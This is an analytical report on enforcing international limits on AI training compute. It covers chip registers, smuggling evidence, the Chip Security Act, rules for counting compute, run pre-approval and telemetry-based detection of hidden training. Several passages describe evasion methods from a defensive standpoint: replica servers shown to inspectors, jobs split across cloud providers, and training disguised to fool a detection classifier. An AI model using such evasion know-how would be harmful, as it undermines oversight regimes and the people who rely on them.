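After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced on 25 September that the United States and China had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. Neither side has offered to limit its chips or its training runs.

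Some of the pressure for a slower pace now comes from AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the speed of their progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Companies could coordinate their speed by capping individual training runs, but so far the two companies' promises concern access for evaluators.

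The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to define "pacing" more precisely. Its proposal would set thresholds for AI systems that automate AI research. Policy would encourage developers that crossed a threshold to move computing power and staff to inference and new applications, or to safety research. Developers would keep their chips and could still train models, so the proposal is neither a hardware ceiling nor a run cap. Like a research budget, it would require an authority to tell research apart from inference.

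Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and their estimates help explain why no state wants to go first. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Aguirre tries to address this problem by making the first step conditional. The United States would order companies under its jurisdiction to stop runs above 10^27 FLOP, urge other countries to do the same, and make clear that it might lift the pause if they refused.

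## Registers, cluster thresholds and production limits

To enforce a hardware limit, an authority has to know where the chips are. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require its parties to list existing chips, move most of them to sites that inspectors can visit, keep the list current, and track every new chip from the factory.

### Declaring and moving existing chips

Each party would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every cluster on its territory above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. A group of slower chips would also exceed this threshold if its combined memory were more than 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues added the memory rule to hinder training runs split among small groups of chips.

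By the same deadline, each party would give the agreement's technical body a register of its clusters. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The party would then have to update it at least every 90 days.

Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. A university with 40 chips in a basement would probably have to send them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each party would have few enough sites for inspectors to cover them all. The draft suggests that an inspection team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Concentrating the chips would also make it easier for other parties to disable them if a government broke the agreement.

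Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the largest sites within days or weeks. Moving the smaller clusters could take longer, because the declared facilities might first need more space. The delay could leave time for a large training run, because 10,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in about 117 days, just within the 120-day window. The ban on such a run would presumably already apply, but inspectors might not yet know where the chips were.

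Parties could instead set the earliest deadlines for the largest sites. They might have 10 days to declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those above 10,000, and so on for smaller sites. Inspectors would reach the most dangerous sites sooner, but owners of smaller clusters would have longer to hide them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments start now, before any agreement exists, by tracking the resale of chips and offering tax breaks to universities and start-ups that move small holdings into large data centres.

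### Transfers and broken chips

A register goes out of date whenever someone moves, sells or scraps a chip. Updating it every 90 days would not be enough to catch a violation, since 1,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. The draft therefore requires 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, even within a country. The technical body must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it.

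An owner could also evade the register by reporting working chips as scrap and keeping them. Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. Nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission.

The normal failure rate indicates how many working chips an owner could otherwise hide by reporting them as failed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at a US supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% each year. At that rate, a country with a million chips would replace 4,500 a year. If it could falsely write off the same number of working chips, it would have enough for a 16-chip cluster in less than two days.

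### New chips and production limits

Monitoring of new chips would begin when factories make the processors and their high-bandwidth memory, and continue through packaging, testing, assembly and sale until the chips are installed in a declared facility. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips.

Parties could normally trade chips with one another, but a sale of chip-making equipment would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory could supply a country with chips for many years after the country left the agreement.

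Koopmanschap and Barten think authorities could make this part of the system work. Three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible today to build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few plants involved. But if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computation, simpler factories, which are easier to hide, would become useful to violators.

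The optional limit on annual production would let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly. It would matter more the earlier it began. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the total ever sold will grow at about the same rate, so a limit adopted a year later would start from a stock up to 2.5 times as large.

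A production limit does almost nothing to stop a run just above a low cap, because existing chips are already more than enough for one. It does restrain breakout, in which a state leaves the agreement and trains the largest model it can before others respond. Scher and colleagues also considered banning all production of AI chips. A ban would leave fewer new chips to divert, but the world would lose the benefit of using new chips, and inspectors would still have to visit the factories.

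### What hidden sites look like from outside

Production monitoring would not find a chip that someone bought before the agreement and failed to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for such chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the permitted amount of computation shrinks. Even when nobody is hiding anything, the chance of detection falls sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

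Cooling equipment is the main clue in satellite images. A site that draws about 10 megawatts may occupy a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out. Sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents tend to use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets.

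Koopmanschap and Barten compared this reasoning with the results of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, but four sites are too few to establish a limit.

Other methods help, but each has its own limits:

- Electricity records can reveal a large load that hardly changes between day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines look similar, however, and an operator that generates its own power doesn't appear in a utility's records at all.
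- Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need access to the country's airspace.
- Sensors that pick up vibration or noise can confirm a suspicion about a particular site, though they have to be close to it.
- Building permits, sales records and whistleblowers can expose sites that look ordinary, but a smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer records.

Satellite images and electricity records are independent of each other, so using both narrows the search more than using either alone.

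Counting chips by owner gives a fuller picture than counting sites. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a named company, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace all but roughly a million of these. Revisions to the underlying data can be that large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction of an error that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

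All of this is harder if the owner is hiding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They also leave out consumer graphics chips and legal obstacles, and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

That last omission is serious for a treaty. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find small clusters through compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians and police investigations. Those powers work well against a private company but are of little use if the government is hiding the chips. Inspectors would then depend on foreign intelligence and challenge inspections, which one party can demand at a site in another's territory.

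### How much hidden hardware a run cap can tolerate

Whether these gaps are tolerable depends on the run cap. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each of four possible caps, assuming 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation. The shortest times are theoretical, because a small run cannot use so many chips efficiently.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
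|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents is about the smallest that satellites reliably find. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, the owner of one undiscovered site of that size could complete a prohibited run nearly every day. If the cap is 10^27 FLOP, the same site would need more than three years for one prohibited run. By then its chips would be near the end of their useful life, and foreign agencies would have had all that time to notice the site.

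If a cluster at the threshold should need two years to reach the training cap, the threshold is 16 chips for a cap of 10^24 and 16,000 chips for a cap of 10^27. The detection methods that Koopmanschap and Barten describe could find only the larger cluster, and only if its owner made no effort to conceal it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that locating clusters becomes uncertain at around 1,000 chips and may be quite difficult below 100. Enforcing their threshold of 16 would therefore depend much more on domestic police work and informants than on satellites.

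Even with the high cap, an incomplete register is a risk, because 16,000 chips are less than 0.1% of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count. A violator would still have to gather those chips in one place, unless low-communication training let many small sites work on one model.

### Evidence from smuggling

American export controls provide the best available evidence of how many chips escape government control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 1.5% of the smuggled total.

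Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the diverted chips described in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted that total for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling to get about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the volume each handled, which gave about 700,000.

Both results rest on weak evidence. For the first method, Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The second method draws on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s,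 but described the data as patchy and probably unreliable.

Customs records offer a partial check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap of this size is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though two countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

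Much of the estimated total comes from two cases. US prosecutors accuse people linked to Super Micro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA servers through a front company. Epoch AI equates that with about 141,000 H100s, although prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China in the indictment. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has proved where the rest went.

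The Super Micro case also bears on inspections. According to the indictment, the defendants displayed non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to check the credentials of the company's representatives on arrival against those the company submitted beforehand.

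Investigators usually find such schemes late. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over servers worth more than $300 million that had allegedly gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) notes that in this and similar cases investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards.

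A treaty would have some advantages over export controls. Selling the controlled chips is legal inside China, so Chinese authorities have no reason to stop the trade, but they would have a duty to do so if China joined the agreement. Monitors would also track each chip until it was installed, whereas sellers today often lose sight of chips after a distributor passes them to smaller resellers. The smuggling figures under export controls therefore probably overstate how much smuggling would occur under a treaty that both countries wanted to enforce. They are of little use for judging how well a treaty would work if a government joined it and then hid chips itself.

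### Checking where a registered chip is

Inspectors can check a register without visiting every site. In one method that Avellar and Grunewald rate highly, inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it hard for an owner to fetch a chip from another country. Staff would still have to look for replicas and swapped serial numbers.

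Random requests work well against large diversions. Suppose a party registers a million chips and secretly diverts 10,000. Each request has a 1% chance of naming a missing chip, so 300 requests have about a 95% chance of naming at least one. If only 16 chips are missing, a 95% chance takes about 170,000 requests. The method also can't find a chip that was never in the register, and the United States has no central registry of chip owners. Avellar and Grunewald want the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces export controls, to create one.

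A cheaper method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. If the reply comes back quickly, the chip must be nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100.

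The check works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it misses diversions during shipping and storage. A cheat can also relay messages from an approved location to a chip somewhere else, because honest replies vary in speed and the verifier has to accept the slow ones. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, each extra millisecond of tolerance allows about 100 more kilometres of optical fibre between the approved location and the chip.

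They propose to reduce the variation by building a 5G radio into the chip's package and having a licensed carrier run a dedicated cell at each site. In their simulations, honest replies varied by only 2.6 milliseconds, and the verifier rejected every message relayed over 300 kilometres. With ordinary 5G, the relay had to be 2,000 kilometres long before the verifier rejected every message. The simulations included only one device per cell, and the researchers have not built the hardware. Even if the design works, it would apply only to chips made with the radio inside, so existing chips would need other checks.

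### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The committee's version does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch, and the department could waive some rules to protect American competitiveness.

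Under that version, periodic audits at the customer's site could satisfy the requirement. Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal training, objects in the forum post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text doesn't require audits to be random, so an owner could prepare for them. The objection is sound, and the replica servers in the Super Micro case show what such preparation can look like.

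In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for confirmation.

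On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small fraction of the chips in use. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that operators install the reporting software on their own machines and can therefore disable or remove it.

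By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text had changed little during the negotiations. The act was not yet law. The Senate separately passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which still needed House approval. It would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

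The Chip Security Act would cover fewer chips than a treaty register needs to. The committee's text applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not cover chips inside the United States, which holds much of the world's AI hardware, and apparently would not cover chips already abroad that never change hands.

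## What counts as one training run

A register shows how many chips a party has and where they are. To enforce a run cap, an authority also needs a rule for which calculations belong to the same run, because developers rarely make a model in one continuous job. For example, a developer might pre-train a base model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, then use 5 × 10^22 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. An older model might also have used 2 × 10^23 FLOP to write some of the pre-training data.

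Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the developer has complied if only the first two items count, because they total 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting the synthetic data raises the total to 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP, which breaks the cap.

### Training that continues after pre-training

Scher and colleagues count pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training runs. Their draft treats post-training as a separate run with a limit of 10^23 FLOP. They chose a separate limit because 50 to 100 existing models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. If the draft counted all of a model's training against the 10^24 FLOP cap, even a hobbyist's small adjustment to one of these models would be a violation.

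The draft does not make clear which limit applies to reinforcement learning on a new model. It defines post-training as any training after a model's pre-training, so the limit might be 10^23 FLOP. But the commentary says this lower limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement, so only the general limit of 10^24 FLOP might apply.

The definitions also leave unclear whether successive runs on the same model count toward one total. Inspectors could refuse a series of large post-training runs, since each would need approval. But a run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval, and a hundred runs just under that size on the same parameters would total nearly 10^24 FLOP. To close this gap, an authority would need to keep a running total of the compute used to train a model's parameters across all runs.

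In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The reinforcement learning in the example uses about 6% of the base model's computation, far less than a third. The one-third rule is a reasonable way to decide who is responsible for a model, but it would make a poor cap because it allows the largest additions to the largest models.

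### Data and parameters taken from other models

The European Commission counts the computation used to generate non-public synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell them apart from other public text.

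A developer that trains a new model on data written by an older one does not have to count the older model's training. If the developer instead copied the older model's parameters into the new one, the Commission would count that training. Suppose the older model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about as much as DeepSeek-R1. Copying its parameters would add all of that to the new model's total, while training on its private output would add only the 2 × 10^23 FLOP used to write the data.

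Distillation means training a model on the output of a more capable "teacher". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses the term "distillation loophole" for leaving the teacher's training out of the count. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which it says was trained partly on output from DeepSeek-R1. V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of training R1. The paper credited a draft of the EU guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version exempts them. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation among the methods that improve a model but fall outside a count of pre-training and post-training.

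In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre closes the loophole by counting every computation whose result could have changed the finished model. If an AI system produced any of the inputs, the total also includes the computation used to train that system, and the same rule applies to that system's own inputs. The tracing stops where a person has significantly changed the input. A developer who paid people to edit synthetic text could therefore argue about how much editing counts as significant.

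Tracing everything is also impractical, because much of the text on web pages now comes from AI systems, and nobody can tell which system wrote which page. For this reason, Casper and colleagues would exempt openly available resources, except those the same developer released within about six months before it began work on the new model. Without that exception, a company could publish a half-trained model and then continue training it with the count reset to zero.

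An exemption for open models is easier to defend in a law that imposes duties than in a treaty that bans large models. Dozens of open models already exceed 10^24 operations, and under a treaty with that cap, the exemption would let anyone use them as teachers without counting the compute used to train them.

### Abandoned and repeated attempts

Developers try many settings before they find good ones. Suppose a company trains 20 trial models, using 6 × 10^22 FLOP on each, and keeps the best. Scher and colleagues include large searches of this kind in their definition of a training run, so the company would apparently have used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and broken the cap. Aguirre leaves out trials that someone discards "on the basis of human judgment", so he would count only 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If a program chose the winner, however, he would count all 20 trials, because each would have influenced the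 result. This distinction is hard to enforce because an engineer who picks the top score from a list does exactly what the program would do.

The EU's exemption for exploratory research and failed experiments has a similar weakness. Casper and colleagues want developers to count discarded branches and repeated calculations, and to submit an itemised report that auditors can check. They would let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the report justifies leaving it out. Under a cap, a developer near the limit would have a strong reason to describe ordinary training as safety work.

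The measured size of a run also depends on the method used. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later, which can increase the arithmetic by as much as a third. A count based on chip-hours includes this repeated work, but an estimate from the model's design does not. The European Commission lets developers leave it out and allows an error margin of 30% of the reported estimate. A run reported at 9 × 10^23 operations could therefore have a true total of 1.17 × 10^24. With that margin, an authority that wanted to be sure no run exceeded a cap of 10^24 would have to refuse any run reported above about 7.7 × 10^23.

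### Converting between number formats

The cap also needs a rule for counting operations at different numerical precisions. Scher and colleagues use the raw count unless the 16-bit equivalent is higher, so an operation in 4-bit, 8-bit or 16-bit precision counts as one. If they convert by bit length, as they do for hardware, a 32-bit operation counts as two.

An informal online proposal suggests counting "standard FLOP" instead, with each multiplication weighted 0.7 if it is 4-bit, 1.0 if 8-bit, 1.2 if 16-bit, 1.3 if 32-bit and 1.33 if 64-bit. The weights reflect the idea that longer numbers make each operation more useful for training, but by far less than their length implies. They are placeholders, and the real values would have to come from experiments on the quality of models trained in each format.

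If a chip works for a day in 16-bit precision and the next day in 8-bit, performing twice as many operations on the second day, the second day's count is double the first under Scher and colleagues' rule but 67% higher in standard FLOP. The sliding scale used for standard FLOP is probably closer to what the developer gains, but negotiators would have to revise it whenever researchers learned to train well in a shorter format. Scher and colleagues' rule needs no such revision, and its errors are on the strict side because it counts a 4-bit operation in full.

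### One model under the different rules

The standard-FLOP proposal also traces a model's history, but only back to September 2021. Developers don't have to account further for data that provably existed before then. The proposal sets one threshold for supervision and a higher one for prohibition but gives no figures, so the table uses a cap of 10^24. The table assumes that the older model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, that its training came after September 2021, and that all the work was in 16-bit precision.

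| Rule | What it counts | Total (FLOP) | Result under its own limits | Result under a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Base model and reinforcement learning, as separate runs | 9 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^22 | Allowed, but both runs need approval | Allowed |
| European Commission | Base model, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 1.15 × 10^24 | Below the 10^25 threshold for extra duties | Broken |
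| Keep the Future Human | The same, plus the older model's training | 5.15 × 10^24 | Allowed (limit 10^27) | Broken |
| Standard FLOP | The same as Keep the Future Human, times 1.2 | 6.2 × 10^24 | No figures given | Broken |

None of the rules that state a ban would forbid the model under their own limits. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest cap but also count computation most narrowly. Under their draft, the developer would have to hand over all its training data when it sought approval, so inspectors would see the synthetic text. They could object to the method, but the computation used to generate the text would not count toward the total.

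In standard FLOP, the base model alone exceeds a 10^24 cap, because its 9 × 10^23 operations in 16-bit precision count as 1.08 × 10^24. In 8-bit precision it would be within the cap. A treaty that took its cap from one proposal and its counting rule from another could therefore ban or permit a model by accident.

### Why reasoning models blur the boundary

Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before they answer, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model generates many attempts, a program or a second model scores them, and the developer updates the first model's parameters. Generating and scoring the attempts are inference, the same kind of calculation used to serve customers.

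Developers rarely publish how much computation reinforcement learning takes. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on the Thomson 1 models, is an exception because it follows the EU's hardware method. Its developers set aside 32 NVIDIA B200 chips for the whole of each reinforcement-learning stage to run a language model that scored answers, and they counted those chips as a separate block. If such a block ran for a month at half its 16-bit speed, it would perform about 10^23 FLOP, which is the entire post-training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. One report can't show how much computation the largest developers use, but this one shows that scoring alone can matter under a strict cap.

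The EU lets developers leave out the computation used to train a model that scores answers, but the exemption doesn't mention running that model. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, so *Thomson*'s approach seems right. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition, and the term most naturally covers the whole cycle of writing answers, scoring them and updating the model.

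But a developer can get a similar effect in two steps, by having the model write many attempts and then fine-tuning it on the best ones. The first step looks like producing synthetic data, which Scher and colleagues don't count. Writing a piece of text takes roughly a third of the arithmetic needed to train on it, so if the developer keeps 5 attempts in every 100, about 87% of the computation goes into writing. The 5 × 10^22 FLOP phase in the example would shrink to a fine-tuning run of 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, below the level at which the draft requires approval.

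The Commission's rule gives the same total under either description because it includes discarded samples, so a cap should probably count private synthetic data even if it ignores the training of the model that generated it. An authority would still have to distinguish inference that produced training data from inference that served customers, and its ability to do so depends on how it checks declared runs.

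### What a hardware limit still bounds

A limit on chips applies regardless of what the developer calls the work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, points out that the total computation a customer uses is an upper bound on any single job, even if nobody knows what the job was. Likewise, the total computation a party's chips can perform is an upper bound on any single job, because pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data generation and failed attempts all have to fit within it.

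One H100-equivalent performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation. A company with fewer than 32,000 of them therefore can't put 10^27 FLOP into a model within a year, so an authority enforcing that cap doesn't need to examine how the company counts compute towards a run. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 32 chips. Almost every serious developer has more than that, so under a low cap nearly every case depends on the rule for counting compute.

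The bound is also useful at the undeclared sites that Scher and colleagues would permit. A group of 16 chips would need 2.3 years to perform the 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP in the example, whether or not the synthetic data is labeled. But chips generating data don't need fast links between them, so ten separate groups of 16 could produce the synthetic part in about 15 days. A cluster threshold does little to prevent this, but a ceiling on total holdings would limit it because it also applies to unconnected chips.

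Neither kind of hardware limit covers computation that someone else has already done. A developer with 16 chips can start from a large open model, or buy answers from a commercial model and train on them. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer who buys answers should use the market price to estimate the computation used to produce them. They also suggest that regulators set a separate threshold for spending, since invoices are easier to audit than another company's chips.

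## Licensed data centres and approval of runs in advance

An authority can apply a rule for counting computation only to runs it knows about. Run pre-approval requires a developer to get permission before it starts any training run above a stated size. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include it. Three of the eight include re-running part of the work afterwards to check that the developer described it truthfully, and only the draft by Scher and colleagues includes both. Aguirre's plan and one other proposal combine approval with cryptographic proofs of what the chips computed.

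Requiring approval in advance stops developers who honestly report a dangerous plan, but later checks have to catch those who report a false plan or carry out extra runs without reporting them.

### One run under the treaty draft

Suppose the developer in the previous section's example wants to pre-train its base model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. This is between the approval level of 10^22 and the ban at 10^24, so under Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues the developer's government must report the run to the agreement's technical body before it starts. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff read the code and data at the training site or through a secure system, under supervision. If they can't see enough of the data, the body may refuse the run for that reason alone.

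Inspectors then check the code against the technical body's list of permitted techniques. A run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on this list. The draft interprets "technique" broadly, to include a model's structure, the rule for adjusting its parameters and the method of dividing work among chips. An unlisted method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. Methods of generating training data also count as techniques, so the body could forbid developers to train on text written by a much larger model.

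The run also needs written approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, who must be present at the site. Either country can refuse or demand changes. Article IV sets no deadline and doesn't require a reason. It applies to every party, so a Brazilian company training a model in Brazil would need American and Chinese consent. The technical body may presume approval for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology.

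The number of applications could be a problem. If a country with a million H100-equivalents used 1% of their computing time for runs of 10^23 FLOP, it would start about 3,100 runs a year, or more than eight a day. Each would need two sets of inspectors and a review of its code and data. Scher and colleagues point out that American nuclear power plants already have two resident inspectors each, but those inspectors work for the plant's own government and don't have to approve several new projects a day.

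Once training begins, the technical body may ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved partway through, and for the finished model. Engineers can make small changes from a pre-approved set but must report each one. If tests reveal worrying abilities or behaviour, the body can order a pause in that run or in a whole class of runs.

The pause may come too late if the developer uses many chips. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would finish this run in 10.5 days, and 10,000 would finish it in 25 hours. One checkpoint a day would give inspectors about ten chances to intervene in the first case and one in the second. The draft leaves the details of monitoring to a later annex, which could require the developer to stop after every 10^23 FLOP and wait for test results, so that adding chips did not shorten the time for review.

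### The lighter version in the cloud

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which can do some of an inspector's work. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes these providers as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers". They can check who their customers are, report unusually large jobs and cut off customers who break the rules, all without reading anyone's code or approving each run.

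In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, and the department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked that order a year later. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include customer checks.

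Providers already charge by the chip-hour, so their bills give a rough measure of each customer's computation. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, or half that at full speed. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, a cautious regulator might therefore ask providers to report anyone who rents more than 140,000 H100-hours. For a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 14 million. The lower threshold would also catch many companies that only serve models to users, and providers would need some way to distinguish them from companies that train models.

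A customer could also stay under either line by dividing the work. Someone who needs 280,000 hours could rent 28,000 from each of ten companies, or open ten accounts with one company under different names. Customer checks work against this only if providers can identify front companies and send their records to one authority that adds them up. Training in ten places at once requires methods that tolerate slow links, but a customer can avoid that difficulty by training with one provider for a week, saving the parameters and continuing with the next.

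*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites an argument by Seferis and Fist that regulators could detect jobs split in this way. The argument depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own chips. Rahman and Tajdari warn that this defence fails if customers can disguise training as something else.

### Recognising training from usage data

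Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a provider could recognise training from readings that NVIDIA chips already produce. Their program used nine of these readings, including power draw, temperature, memory use and traffic between the chip and its host computer. Sampling them once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip, and the readings contain none of the customer's code, data or parameters. An earlier method using more detailed measurements slowed work by 1,200% to 5,300%.

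Researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included training, inference and unrelated jobs such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They used the readings to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. When nobody was trying to hide what a chip was doing, the classifier labelled 98.2% of cases correctly. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

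The researchers then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to catch them. The table shows the share of disguised runs that the classifier detected, given as a range because each round included several disguises. In the last column, the classifier had been trained on other disguises but not on the one in the test.

| Type of disguise | Before retraining | After retraining on other disguises |
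|---|---|---|
| Varying how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| Combined methods on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| Combined methods on several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
| Methods designed with the classifier's internals | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The last row is for an evader who has obtained a copy of the classifier. One evasion method ran the copy alongside the real work and trained only while the copy did not flag the chip. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as a disaster scenario, but a regulator would have to give the classifier to many cloud companies, and any of them could leak it.

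Rahman and Tajdari argue that defenders have a lasting advantage because training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. An evader can dilute training with other work, but then it has to rent more chips or wait longer, which they consider too expensive at the scale of the largest models. The argument is weaker for a company that already serves millions of users, because it has plenty of genuine inference to mix in. The classifier did catch at least 99.6% of the disguises that used several chips, but those tests used machines with at most eight chips, and a large run uses thousands.

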